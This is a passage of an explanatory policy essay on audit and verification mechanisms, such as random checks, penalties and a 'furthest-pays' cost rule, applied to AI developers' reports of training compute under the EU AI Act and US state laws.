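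A low penalty limits how much the outcome can depend on the reports. Mylovanov and Zapechelnyuk (2017), in *Optimal Allocation with Ex-post Verification and Limited Penalties*, consider a grant agency that awards one prize and later learns, at no cost, how good the winner was, but can then destroy only part of the winner's benefit. If the agency chooses the highest claim, everyone claims the maximum, because a weak applicant has almost no chance of winning by telling the truth, while one who lies and wins keeps part of the prize even after the penalty.

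To keep weak applicants honest, the agency must give them a reasonable chance of winning. If the penalty destroys 40% of the prize, an honest weak applicant's chance must be at least 60% of the strongest applicant's. With few applicants, the best rule still chooses the highest claim but limits how high or low a claim can be. With many, it shortlists everyone who claims to be above a threshold, adds some of the others at random, and draws the winner by lot. When the verifier's bill is small, the equivalent would be a settlement rule that gives an unchecked report little influence on the settled figure.

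*An Enforcement Foundation for Constrained Equal Awards* (2026) makes a similar point about dividing an estate. Suppose two people each have a true claim of $60 on a $100 estate, and one of them claims $90. If the estate pays in proportion to claims, the exaggeration raises that person's share from $50 to $60. Constrained equal awards gives everyone the same amount, up to the size of their claim, so both still receive $50. The paper proves that this rule needs the fewest audits in a model where each claim is either high or low and audits are perfect. A rule of this kind lowers G in the break-even condition, so the designer can lower p without raising the penalty.

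Another way to save money is to skip checks that can't affect the decision. In *Costly Verification in Collective Decisions* (Erlanson and Kleiner, 2020), people vote for or against a policy and can back their vote with a specific claim about how much it matters. The decision-maker subtracts the cost of checking from each claim, and checks a claim only if it changes the result. For example, say a plain vote in favour counts as 3 and a specific claim counts as 8. If the other votes add up to −5, the policy passes only with the specific claim, so the decision-maker checks it. If they add up to −1, the policy passes with either kind of vote, so the claim doesn't need checking.

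Sometimes a verifier can check only one of several figures. *Strategic Communication with Minimal Verification* (Carroll and Egorov, 2017) gives the example of a firm that wants to know a programmer's mathematics and coding skills but can test only one. The firm asks the candidate for the ratio between the two skills, then picks one to test, with each skill's probability equal to its claimed share of the total. An honest candidate with 6 in mathematics and 4 in coding has a 60% chance of taking the mathematics test. If the candidate instead claims the skills are equal, the firm doubles whichever score it sees and is equally likely to infer a total of 12 or 8. The average is still 10, so the candidate gains nothing by lying. This works when the candidate's reward depends on the sum of the skills. If the reward rises more steeply when both skills are high together, the firm can't always learn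 the truth from one test.

### Checks that change over time

When the same parties report repeatedly, a verifier can threaten to exclude a dishonest party from future rounds. *Non-Monetary Mechanism Design without Priors* (Dai, Blanchard and Jaillet, 2025) studies a planner who, in each round, gives a resource such as computing time to whoever reports the greatest need. The planner can't charge anyone or take the resource back, but it can audit the winner and permanently exclude a liar.

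The simplest version audits every winner with the same probability p. A lie gains at most 1 unit of benefit in the current round and puts all future benefits at risk with probability p. A participant therefore stays honest if

p × expected future benefit ≥ 1.

With a 10% chance of an audit, that means at least 10 units of future benefit. Most participants may have that much to lose early on, but they don't near the end, so the threat no longer deters them from lying. A fixed audit probability therefore wastes audits on people who would be honest anyway and provides too few for people with little left to lose.

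Dai and colleagues' main scheme raises the audit probability as fewer rounds remain, and for participants who seldom win. The planner must estimate how often each participant would win, so the scheme lets other participants flag an estimate that looks wrong. The number of audits grows only with the logarithm of the number of rounds. Going from 1,000 rounds to a million would roughly double the bound on audits, while under a fixed 10% audit rate it would raise the expected number from 100 to 100,000.

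*Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (2026) uses "adaptive" differently, to mean that the auditor decides whom to audit after seeing that round's reports. Under one of the paper's assumptions, this has no advantage over announcing the audit probabilities in advance. That is compatible with Dai and colleagues' result, because their savings come from changing the probabilities as fewer rounds remain.

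A mine and a refiner with years of business ahead of them are like the early participants. A company about to be sold or a state planning to leave an agreement is closer to the end and needs more checks.

### Why a verifier that expects honesty may not check

All these schemes assume that the verifier will carry out the checks it has announced, but a scheme that works makes the checks look pointless. Border and Sobel point out that the collector would rather not audit, because it already knows that the report is true and will have to pay a rebate after confirming it. If people realise this, they have no reason to be honest.

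In Border and Sobel's model, the collector may be unable to keep its promise of a rebate. For example, if bandits are certain to take everything once they have searched a house, their best option is a scheme without random audits, which generally raises less money. Border and Sobel suggest addressing this problem with a bureaucracy whose staff have their own reasons to follow the rules.

The furthest-pays rule has a similar problem when one party decides whether to call the verifier. Suppose the buyer always reports honestly, and the seller can either report honestly or exaggerate to gain $3,000 at the buyer's expense. The verifier is always accurate and charges $2,000. If the buyer calls the verifier and the seller has exaggerated, the buyer recovers the $3,000 and the seller pays the whole fee. If the seller was honest, they split the fee and the buyer loses $1,000.

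If the seller were always honest, the buyer would never check, and if the buyer never checked, the seller would always lie. In equilibrium, both choose at random. The seller lies 25% of the time, just often enough for checking to break even for the buyer, and the buyer checks 75% of the time, just often enough for lying to break even for the seller.

| Charges | Buyer checks | Seller lies |
|---|---|---|
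| $2,000 bill | 75% | 25% |
| $6,000 bill | 50% | 50% |
| $2,000 bill, plus a $4,000 fine paid to the government | 37.5% | 25% |
| $2,000 bill, plus a $4,000 fine paid to the buyer | 37.5% | 12.5% |

Tripling the verification bill makes the seller lie more often. A seller caught lying pays more, but so does a buyer who checks an honest seller, so the buyer checks less often. When verification is certain, by contrast, a larger bill always reduces exaggeration.

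A fine paid to the government makes checks less frequent and leaves the rate of lying unchanged. This is a known result about inspections, which *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026) calls the "paradox of penalties". The paper applies it to an AI system that solves problems and an auditor that checks its work. In laboratory experiments the paper cites, people inspected less when penalties were higher, but offenders responded to the penalties more than the theory predicts. A fine may therefore be more useful than the table suggests.

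Paying the fine to the buyer cuts lying in half because the buyer then has more reason to check. It could also encourage the buyer to call the expert over honest errors in the hope of collecting the fine.

The verifier could instead commit in advance to a rate of checking. The guarantee of truthful reports in *Optimal Regulation and Information Institutions with Hidden Network Equilibria* (2026) depends on such a commitment and on fines that the regulator can collect. One way to commit would be to hold a public lottery that selects shipments for the expert, because people could see whether the checks took place. *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* points out that if the rate is secret, the rate people believe in is the one that matters.

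Without a binding commitment, the designer can choose payments that make some random checking credible. *Adaptive Contracts for Cost-Effective AI Delegation* (2026) analyses this approach. Alternatively, the verifier can delegate checking to a separately paid inspector, much like Border and Sobel's bureaucracy, although the inspector might collude with the party under inspection.

### The right to demand verification

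If either party can demand a check, the risk of paying for it discourages frivolous demands. It also discourages some good ones. Suppose a challenger has a probability q of being right, gains B if it is, and pays the whole bill if it isn't. A challenge is worthwhile when

qB > (1 − q)C.

With a $2,000 bill, a challenger who is 90% sure of being right but has only $200 at stake should not challenge, because it expects to gain $180 and pay $200. A challenger with a 10% chance of being right and $50,000 at stake should challenge, because it expects to gain $5,000 and pay $1,800. The bill therefore deters challenges with little money at stake more reliably than challenges that are probably wrong.

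Making the least accurate party pay for verification also favours whoever is richer. Someone with $1,500 may be unable to risk a $2,000 bill even with an excellent case, while a large company would hardly notice the cost. If the richer party knows this, it can exaggerate with little fear of a challenge. Zumer and colleagues find a related problem when an estate pays in proportion to claims. Any cost of proving a true claim can then lead honest people to claim too little. A designer could limit the harm by scaling the bill to the amount at stake, or by having a public fund pay when the challenger had good grounds but turned out to be wrong.

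Two arms-control treaties partly take the second approach, by making the requester's liability depend on abuse instead of error. Under Article IX of the Chemical Weapons Convention, any member state can request a challenge inspection of another. The 41-member Executive Council can stop the inspection within 12 hours if three-quarters of its members vote that the request is frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the convention's scope. After an inspection, the council reviews whether the requesting state abused its right to request one and, if so, considers whether that state should pay some of the cost.

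The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which has not entered into force, makes inspections harder to start because at least 30 of the 51 members of its Executive Council must approve each one. If the council rejects a request as frivolous or abusive, or ends an inspection for that reason, Article IV lets the council charge the requesting state for the preparations. The council can also suspend that state's right to request inspections or to sit on the council.

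A state that makes a reasonable request and turns out to be wrong owes nothing under these provisions, which protects poorer states better than the furthest-pays rule would. But someone has to judge whether a request was abusive, and the members of a political council may vote with their allies, whereas the furthest-pays rule only requires comparing numbers.

There is little experience to show which approach works better. No state requested a challenge inspection in the first 25 years after the Chemical Weapons Convention took effect in 1997. The possible charge is probably not the main reason, because a state that publicly accuses another of hiding chemical weapons risks retaliation and embarrassment, which would matter far more to it than the charge.

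## Several developers, each reporting its own figure

A mine and a refiner report the same quantity, but one wants a high figure and the other a low one. If several developers each report their own compute, they may all want to understate it, leaving nobody with a reason to report a high figure that offsets a low one. The furthest-pays rule then penalizes a developer only for being less accurate than all the others.

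### Putting errors on one scale

Measuring errors as percentages keeps the largest developer from nearly always being furthest off, but it counts overreporting as a larger error than underreporting by the same factor. A developer that reports half the verifier's figure is 50% off, while one that reports double is 100% off. Comparing the logarithms of the figures would treat these errors as equal, since each is off by a factor of two.

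Some developers are also harder to measure. Suppose one trains in a single data centre, where the verifier's σ is 2%, and another rents chips from several clouds, where it is 8%. If both report the exact truth, the one that rents will still be further from the verifier's figure about 84% of the time. Dividing each error by its σ would make the two equally likely to pay, but it would also let the developer that rents misreport by more and give it a reason to stay hard to measure.

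### Coming last

Suppose a verifier checks three developers, Alder, Birch and Cedar, at a cost of $1 million each. Alder's report is 2% below the verifier's figure, Birch's is 10% below and Cedar's is 25% below. Cedar pays the whole $3 million, including the cost of checking the other two.

Birch pays nothing for its misreport, and would still have paid nothing if its error had been as high as 24%. Cedar would have saved nothing by cutting its error from 25% to 11%, because it would still have been the least accurate.

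If all three understate by 20% and the verifier measures them equally well, only measurement error decides which one is judged least accurate. Each then pays $1 million on average, the same as if all three were honest.

### Whether a shared misreport can last without an agreement

If the verifier checks every report and its own figure is always final, developers gain nothing by understating. Each developer can then cut its expected bill by reporting slightly closer to the truth than the others, so the shared misreport breaks down. It can last only if developers gain from understating, for example because most reports go unchecked.

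Let g be what a developer gains from each percentage point of understatement, after allowing for the chance that a check corrects the figure. Let s be the standard deviation, in percentage points, of the gap between an honest report and the verifier's figure. When all three developers understate by the same large amount, going further raises a developer's expected bill at a rate of

C / (2s√π) per percentage point.

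With a $3 million bill and s of 3 points, this is about $282,000. If g is higher, each developer gains by understating more than the others, however much they all understate already. All three will then understate by as much as they think the regulator will believe, even without an agreement.

If g is only $100,000, developers compete to understate less. A developer that reduces its understatement from 20% to 19% gives up $100,000 and saves about $260,000. This continues until each understates by slightly less than one point. They stop short of full honesty because the first small understatement costs almost nothing. An honest report is as likely to be too high as too low, so lowering it slightly increases the error in some cases and reduces it in others.

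But a developer can also choose to be the least accurate, because the bill is capped. If Cedar understates by 30% while the other two are nearly honest, it gains about $2.9 million and pays only $2 million more than before. Alder and Birch can then understate by 20% at almost no cost, because Cedar will nearly always be further off. Cedar may respond by moving closer to them, and the three figures might never stabilize.

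Developers that report every year have another way to sustain a shared misreport. If each point of understatement is worth $100,000, understating by 20% earns each developer $2 million a year. A developer that quietly cut its understatement to about 16% would gain roughly $390,000 in the first year, mostly by shifting the bill to the others. If the others then started competing too, it would lose about $1.9 million in every later year. Patient developers could therefore keep understating by 20% without discussing it, provided they could see each other's results. A regulator that published each developer's error would make this easier, although with s at 3 points the developers would find it hard to tell a 4-point change from chance.

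An experiment gives some reason to doubt that this would happen. Cason, Friesen and Gangadharan (2014), in *Regulatory Performance of Audit Tournaments and Compliance Observability*, put 120 students into groups of five for 25 rounds. Each student chose an output of up to 40 units, then reported a figure for it and paid a charge for every unit reported. In some groups, a computer inspected two members at random. In others, it estimated everyone's output with some error and inspected the two members with the largest gaps between estimate and report.

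Ranking the students cut misreporting to about a third of its level under random inspection. Misreporting was also about half of what theory predicted and stayed fairly stable over the 25 rounds, so the groups do not seem to have learned to misreport together. However, competition made the misreports smaller without making them much rarer, and about 70% to 90% of students still under-reported in a typical round. Unlike a developer under the furthest-pays rule, the students also paid a fine that grew with the amount they had hidden.

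Developers will differ in how much they gain by understating. The dissertation *Three Essays on Strategic Misreporting* reports experiments in which ranking reduced misreporting whether participants faced the same reporting costs or different ones, though by less than predicted.

### Three repairs

A regulator could charge each developer for its own error, charge every developer whose error exceeds a set tolerance, or focus its checks on the most suspicious reports. The table compares versions of the first two with the furthest-pays rule. It also includes splitting the fixed bill in proportion to error, which doesn't help.

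| Charge | Alder (2% off) | Birch (10% off) | Cedar (25% off) | Each developer, if all are 20% off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Furthest pays | $0 | $0 | $3 million | $1 million on average |
| Bill split in proportion to error | $0.16 million | $0.81 million | $2.03 million | $1 million |
| $200,000 per point of own error | $0.4 million | $2 million | $5 million | $4 million |
| Cost of own check if more than 6% off | $0 | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |

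Splitting the bill in proportion to error makes Birch pay something, but if all three developers are equally far off, each pays a third. Multiplying everyone's error by ten would leave the shares unchanged.

Under a fixed rate per point, a developer's charge doesn't depend on how accurate the others are, so it pays as much for a misreport they all share as for one it makes alone. Cedar's charge exceeds the whole bill, so it is effectively a fine. At $200,000 a point and with g at $100,000, each developer would still understate by about 2 points, and an honest one would pay about $480,000 a year for ordinary measurement error.

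Honest developers pay less under the tolerance. With s at 3 points, an honest report is more than 6% off only about one time in 20, so an honest developer pays about $50,000 a year on average. A 20% understatement raises that to $1 million, so the shared misreport does draw a larger charge than honesty. But the understatement earns $2 million, so the charge would have to be more than twice as large to deter it in this example. Once a report is outside the tolerance, misreporting by more doesn't increase the charge, just as under an audit clause.

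Checking only suspicious reports saves money, but how the auditor chooses among them matters. Tan and Yim (2011), in *Deterrence Effect of Auditing Rules*, studied a rule that caps the number of audits at what the auditor can afford and picks which suspicious reports to audit at random. They found that this rule could deter misreporting as effectively as auditing suspicious reports at a constant rate, on a smaller budget.

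With a limited number of checks, though, each misreporter makes the others less likely to be caught. Suppose the regulator can make only one check, a 20% understatement is worth $2 million if nobody checks it, and a developer that is caught loses that gain and pays $1 million. A lone misreporter is certain to be caught and loses $1 million. If all three misreport, each has a two-thirds chance of escaping and expects to gain $1 million. Universal honesty and universal misreporting are therefore both stable, depending on what the developers expect of one another. Checking the most suspicious report, rather than choosing one at random, makes universal misreporting less stable because each developer then wants to look slightly less suspicious than the others.

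The regulator also needs a basis for judging which reports are suspicious. Fišar, Krčál, Špalek and colleagues (2025), in *A competitive audit selection mechanism with incomplete information*, gave 200 people random incomes of up to 200 Czech crowns and asked them to declare the income for tax. They compared random audits with two systems that ranked people within groups of five. One made an audit more likely for people who declared less than others in their group, and the other for people who hid more, to imitate a tax office with its own rough estimate of each income.

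| Audit selection | Average declared | Predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 53 | 0 |
| By low declaration | 63 | 50 |
| By estimated amount hidden | 71 | 60 |

Ranking people by what they declared led to more audits of people who really were poor, and did not raise significantly more revenue, in the statistical sense, than random audits. A regulator that checked whoever reported the least compute would likewise spend much of its budget on developers that really had used little.

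In the predicted equilibrium for the last row, everyone with an income above 45 crowns hides exactly 45. They do this without any agreement, because hiding the same amount as everyone else keeps the chance of an audit at its usual level. In the experiment, people hid about 27 crowns on average.

### Checking bold claims more often

In *Truthful Reporting of Competence with Minimal Verification*, Meir, Wagner and Ben-Porat (2026) propose a main scheme that does not compare reporters with one another. They imagine a home exam in which students report their own marks and the teacher can retest some students. Every student wants the highest mark possible. The scheme must make honesty at least as good for each student as any lie, whatever the other students do, and it must never give an honest student less than their true mark.

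Suppose retests are exact and marks run from 0 to 1. The teacher chooses a cutoff γ and a fine ξ, and then follows these steps:

1. A student who reports γ or less gets γ without a retest.
2. A student who reports a higher mark t faces a retest with probability (t − γ)/(t + ξ).
3. If there is no retest, or the retest confirms the report, the student gets t.
4. If the retest contradicts the report, the student gets −ξ.

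With a cutoff of 0.6 and no fine, the teacher retests 25% of students who report 0.8. A weak student who falsely reports 0.8 has a 75% chance of getting 0.8 and otherwise gets nothing, for an average of 0.6. Reporting 1 brings a 40% chance of a retest and the same average, so neither lie gets the student more on average than the 0.6 available by telling the truth.

The drawback of this scheme is that weak students get higher scores than they deserve. Meir and colleagues call the average excess the bias, and prove that no scheme meeting their requirements can reduce both the bias and the number of retests below what some cutoff achieves. If scores were distributed as they are in the SAT, the US college admissions test, the teacher could keep the bias below 5% by retesting 20% of students, without fining anyone.

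Students gain nothing here by misreporting together, because no student's treatment depends on the others' reports. For compute, though, the "mark" would be light regulation, and the weak students would be the developers with the most compute. The cutoff would lead the regulator to treat the largest of them as smaller than they are, which is the error it would least want. A large fine avoids this. If the fine is nine times the top mark, the teacher can set the cutoff at zero, give everyone the true mark, and retest even the highest claims only 10% of the time.

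To choose a cutoff that achieves a particular bias, the teacher needs to know roughly how marks are distributed. If the teacher doesn't know this, they can calculate a separate cutoff for each student from everyone else's reports, so that no student can influence their own cutoff. This requires no extra retests and adds at most 1/n to the bias, where n is the number of students.

### When the retest is noisy

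If retests contain error, the cutoff scheme will sometimes punish honest students. Meir and colleagues' simplest alternative makes the chance of a retest equal to the reported mark. A student who isn't retested gets the reported mark plus 0.25, and one who is retested gets twice the retest result, minus 0.75.

A student whose results average 0.6 can expect a mark of 0.61 by reporting 0.6, but only 0.57 by reporting 0.8. The inflated report lowers the expected mark because the higher mark for avoiding a retest doesn't make up for the more frequent retests. Honest reporting gives every student the highest expected mark, as long as the retest is right on average.

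If true marks are spread evenly from 0 to 1, the teacher retests half the class under this scheme, and the bias is about 0.08. An unlucky honest student can get a mark as low as −0.75. A more flexible version lets the teacher retest only a third of the class, with a bias of about 0.05, but the lowest possible mark falls to about −3.85. Meir and colleagues don't know whether a better scheme exists for noisy retests.

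### When the regulator knows the group

The last scheme, the histogram mechanism, needs no retests if everyone behaves as predicted. The teacher must know exactly how many students deserve each mark, but not which ones. The teacher counts the reports at each mark, finds the highest mark that too many students have claimed, and retests everyone who claimed it. The teacher then marks the retested students using a formula that, on average, rewards them for reporting their true level.

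Suppose three students deserve 60, four deserve 70 and three deserve 80, and everyone who deserves less than 80 claims 10 marks too many. Seven students now claim 80, so the teacher retests all seven. The four who lied would have done better by claiming 70. If they do, seven students claim 70, and the three who deserve 60 face the retest. The shared misreport breaks down from the highest mark, and in the only equilibrium everyone is honest and the teacher retests nobody. This works even with noisy retests, and the bias can be as small as the teacher likes.

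Several of the assumptions would fail with only a handful of AI developers. No regulator knows exactly how many developers belong at each level, and with five well-known companies, knowing that would come close to knowing each company's level. Estimating the distribution from the other reports doesn't work either, because 1/n is 0.5% of the scale for 200 students but 20% for five developers.

Two developers could also swap claims. If one that belongs at 70 claims 80 and one that belongs at 80 claims 70, the counts match and nobody checks. The developer that claims 70 loses by this, but the other might pay it to agree, or the same parent company might own both. Meir and colleagues also assume that everyone wants a higher mark, but developers' motives are mixed.

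A regulator might still know the group's total, perhaps from chip sales. If the total is 300 units and the reports add up to 240, the regulator knows the group has understated by 20%, even if every developer is off by the same proportion, but it wouldn't know whom to charge.

*Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* finds no benefit in adjusting audits to the pattern of reports, but its model has so many reporters that no single report changes the pattern. That result doesn't apply to five developers, where each report is a fifth of the pattern, so adjusting audits could help. The paper also judges each audit policy by the equilibrium that is worst for the auditor, a precaution well suited to shared misreporting.

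### Dividing a shared compute limit

If an agreement capped the total compute of several developers, each would have a reason to exaggerate how much it needed. Giving every developer an equal share, up to the size of its claim, could then limit the number of checks. *An Enforcement Foundation for Constrained Equal Awards* finds that this rule needs the fewest audits.

Suppose two developers share 3 units. Each has a documented need for 1 unit and may claim 3 if it has an additional project. The penalty for a false claim is worth 1 unit. If both claim 1, each gets 1. If one falsely claims 3, it gets 2 under equal awards and 2.25 if the agreement divides the compute in proportion to claims. By the same break-even reasoning as for random checks, audits remove the incentive to lie if their probability is at least 50% under equal awards or at least 56% under proportional division.

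The paper also shows how to choose whom to audit when both developers might lie. Suppose the limit is 4 units and both falsely claim 3, so each gets 2 if nobody checks. If the regulator tosses a separate coin for each developer, sometimes only one liar is caught, and the other gets 3. Lying then brings 1.25 units on average, compared with 1 for honesty. If the regulator instead tosses one coin to decide whether to check both developers or neither, it does the same number of audits on average, but lying brings an average of only 1 unit, so the developers gain nothing by lying together.

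At that point a developer does equally well by lying or reporting honestly, so the regulator would want to audit slightly more often. The proof also assumes that every developer has the same documented need. Real developers' needs differ greatly, and the largest would probably resist a rule that gave it no more than a much smaller rival with an unmet claim.

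## Applying the rule to reported training compute

Training compute should suit the furthest-pays rule better than most things a developer could report, because it is a count of arithmetic operations that both the developer and an outsider can estimate by standard methods. However, honest estimates of compute can differ by far more than a mine's and a refiner's assays do.

### Two ways to calculate it

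One method starts from the model. A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, the chips perform about two operations per parameter (one of the adjustable numbers inside the model) to make a prediction, and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters. Training compute is therefore roughly

6 × parameters × tokens.

Training a model with 200 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens takes about 6 × (2 × 10^11) × 10^13, or 1.2 × 10^25, operations.

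The other method starts from the chips:

number of chips × seconds of use × peak speed × utilisation.

Utilisation is the share of peak speed that chips achieve in practice. Suppose the developer trained the same model on 5,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 75 days. Each chip has a peak speed of about 989 trillion operations per second. If utilisation was 40%, the total is about 1.28 × 10^25 operations, 7% more than the first estimate.

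Real estimates are often further apart. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research centre, compared the two methods on 23 pairs of estimates and found that the estimates in each pair differed by a factor of 1.4 on average. Earlier research it cites puts the largest difference at about a factor of two.

One source of error is utilisation, which usually lies between 20% and 60%. Another is number format. Chips run about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones, so using the wrong peak speed can put the estimate off by a factor of two. The first method needs care with models that use only some of their parameters for each token, because only the active parameters count. It works well for conventional models. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, it gives 3.8 × 10^25 operations, compared with 4.06 × 10^25 from a more detailed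 calculation.

Erben and colleagues recommend that developers report both estimates and that the regulator use their geometric mean (the square root of their product). A developer with estimates of 0.9 × 10^25 and 1.26 × 10^25 then couldn't stay below a threshold of 10^25 by choosing the lower one, because the regulator would use about 1.06 × 10^25.

### Laws that depend on the figure

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training compute exceeds 10^25 operations. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks after the model crosses this threshold or the developer learns that it will. It must also evaluate the model, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model against cyberattacks. The Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) treat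 training compute above 10^23 operations as a sign that a model is general-purpose.

EU law also produces a figure that someone could verify. Erben and colleagues explain that developers of general-purpose models must record their training compute in technical documents and give these to the AI Office on request. Some open-source models are exempt. The Commission has been able to fine developers for breaches since August 2026.

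Developers may use either method, or any other, if in their best judgement the result is accurate to within 30% of the figure they report. They must also record how they made the estimate, as WilmerHale's *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) notes. A report of 0.95 × 10^25 therefore allows for a true figure as high as 1.235 × 10^25, well above the threshold. The threshold still applies to the compute a developer actually used. And a developer whose own best estimate is 1.2 × 10^25 could hardly call 0.95 × 10^25 its best judgement, even though the difference is within the 30% margin.

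California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, use the same threshold as Illinois, 10^26 operations. California's law counts compute from later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, but it sets no permitted error and doesn't require developers to file their compute figures with the state. The furthest-pays rule would have no reported figures to compare in California until the state asked developers for them.

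### How accounting choices move an honest figure

Two people can agree on every fact about a training run and still report different totals, because they may disagree about whether to count repeated calculations. Suppose again that a developer declares 10^25 operations but the chips, which repeated some calculations, performed 1.5 × 10^25. The European Commission leaves such repeats out, so under EU rules 10^25 is correct and the model has not crossed the threshold. A verifier that measured the chips' activity would find 50% more. If a cloud company had reported 1.4 × 10^25 from its own records, the developer would pay for the verification despite having followed the law. Before anyone reports, the parties need to agree on whether repeats count.

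Developers also train models on synthetic data generated by other models. Under the Commission's guidelines, the compute used to generate this data counts unless the data is publicly accessible. If a developer generates 100 samples and keeps the best 10, the compute for all 100 counts. Generating data can take more compute than the rest of training combined. AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the game of Go by playing against itself, used about 5.4 × 10^13 operations to generate each move and about 10^11 to learn from it. Leaving out the generation would have made its training compute look several hundred times smaller.

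In distillation, a new model learns from the outputs of a stronger "teacher" model. The guidelines don't count the compute used to train the teacher. Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, think this kind of exclusion invites abuse. They point to the Chinese company DeepSeek, which reported spending less than $6 million on its V3 model. That sum left out the cost of R1, a more powerful model that V3 had learned from. They would also count discarded runs, since a developer may train several versions of a model and release only the best. The Commission excludes compute used for exploratory research and other work that improved the model only by teaching the developer's staff something.

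Fine-tuning used to add too little compute to matter much. Erben and colleagues estimate that one stage of it added about 1% to the compute for Llama 3.1 405B. For R1, however, training after the initial stage took about 20% of the total. If later training took the same share for a model that used 0.9 × 10^25 operations in initial training, its total would be about 1.13 × 10^25. A developer could therefore cross the EU threshold months after its first report, even if that report was honest.

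The next table applies three sets of accounting rules to one invented project. All figures are in units of 10^25 operations.

| Activity | European Commission | Erben and colleagues | Casper and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final training run | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Fine-tuning | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Private synthetic data | 0.15 | – | 0.15 |
| Repeated calculations | – | – | 0.28 |
| Discarded runs | – | – | 0.40 |
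| Training the teacher model | – | – | 0.60 |
| Total | 1.10 | 0.95 | 2.38 |

The project is above the EU threshold under two of the three sets of rules and below it under the third, and the highest total is two and a half times the lowest. Erben and colleagues would also let developers skip detailed tracking of minor activities that together use less than 20% of the compute, unless the regulator asks about them. They argue this is harmless because thresholds are meant to separate models that differ by a factor of ten. But it could move a total from just above the EU threshold to below it, since removing 20% from 1.2 × 10^25 leaves 0.96 × 10^25.

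Casper and colleagues want developers to file itemised reports that justify each estimate and exemption. These reports would help the furthest-pays rule a great deal, because the verifier could recalculate every party's total under the legal definition before comparing them. Nobody would then pay for using the wrong definition in good faith. Someone would still have to decide which work is done only to reduce risks to society, because Casper and colleagues would exempt that work.

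### What a verifier could measure

Reviewing the developer's documents is the cheapest form of verification. A regulator can check whether the model-based and chip-based estimates agree, and compare both with the electricity the training run used. Erben and colleagues would treat a gap of more than a factor of ten as evidence of a breach. But honest estimates can differ by a factor of two, so a small misreport would be hard to distinguish from an ordinary disagreement between methods. The developer also supplies all the documents, and they can be consistent with each other but false.

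Outside estimates are more independent. A cloud company knows how many chips a customer rented and for how long, because it bills for them. If it assumes 40% utilisation, its estimate will be twice the true figure if utilisation was really 20%, and a third too low if it was 60%. The customer may also have used some of the chips for other work, so rental records give only an upper limit on training compute. It isn't clear that EU law lets the regulator demand these records, and about 75% of data centres are outside Europe. Some developers own their data centres, or belong to the same company as the cloud provider.

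Test scores are another outside check. Models trained with more compute generally perform better, so a regulator could look into any model that performs suspiciously well for its reported compute. However, a better training method would have the same effect, so a high score justifies asking questions but not charging anyone.

A more precise approach is to repeat part of the training. The verifier takes a copy of the model that the developer saved partway through, repeats the next few steps with the declared data, and checks whether the result matches the next saved copy. Repeating the whole run from a fresh start wouldn't work. *SciCheck* (2026) explains that two runs with different random starting points produce different models that are equally valid. Even short repeats don't match perfectly when the verifier uses different hardware. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) found in experiments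 that the differences stayed small but grew with the length of the repeated section.

If the sections match, the verifier can be fairly confident that the declared steps took place, and can count their operations almost exactly. Repeating 1% of a $30 million run would cost about $300,000. The verifier would also need a secure place to rerun the sections, because the developer would have to hand over its model and data. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* calls a data centre that both sides trust "a tall order".

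Chips could also count their own operations. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes attaching a secure processor to each AI chip. The processor counts the operations behind each result and sends the count with the result as a receipt. Later chips add their own operations, and the receipts for the finished model add up to its total training compute. The processors have to avoid counting the same work twice, but they wouldn't need to store much. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) estimates that a log covering a million sources of computation would take about 30 megabytes.

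The obstacle is that nobody has deployed the hardware. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, engineers could probably design and test one version in less than two years and fit it to existing chips. In *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang think custom chips good enough for verification would take six to ten years.

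In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, Cankaya suggests using existing equipment. Devices on the network cables would record the data that passes between chips. The developer would keep the records and give the verifier only a digital fingerprint of each one, which would show whether the record had since been changed without revealing its contents. The verifier could later pick records at random and have the recorded computations re-run in a sealed facility. Cankaya wants the equipment to cost less than 10% of the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%, but the proposal is a working draft and nobody has yet built the system.

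Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose a cryptographic proof that would let a developer show how much compute it used without revealing the model's design. Before training starts, the developer publishes fingerprints of its training procedure, data and starting parameters, along with a maximum number of operations. During training, it publishes fingerprints of intermediate results. The auditor picks some steps at random, and the developer must prove that it carried them out as declared. Each proof includes a running total of operations and fails if the total exceeds the maximum. If an error affects 1% of the entries in a large calculation, checking 4,605 entries at random would miss it only about once in 10^20 attempts.

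They estimate that this would add 2% to 10% to the cost of training, or $2 million to $10 million for a $100 million run. An earlier estimate put the extra computing for cryptographic proofs at about 500,000 times the original computation. But they say a proof of concept is about three years away, and the design doesn't yet cover reinforcement learning, training across several data centres or models that use only some of their parameters at a time. Nobody has yet produced a cryptographic proof for the parameter-adjusting part of training in a model with even a million parameters. If the method did work, the furthest-pays rule would add little for declared runs, because two parties would have almost no room to disagree.

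For now, a σ of 15% would be good for a verifier. Document review seems unable to achieve that, but a successful re-run would be more accurate.

### A developer just above the threshold

Suppose a developer's true compute under the legal definition is 1.2 × 10^25, so the EU duties apply. A challenger, perhaps the cloud company that supplied the chips, reports 1.3 × 10^25. The regulator calls in a verifier at random half the time. If it does, the verifier's figure is final, and whichever party is further from it pays the $1 million bill. Otherwise, the regulator accepts the developer's figure. The verifier's σ is 15% of the true value, or 0.18 × 10^25.

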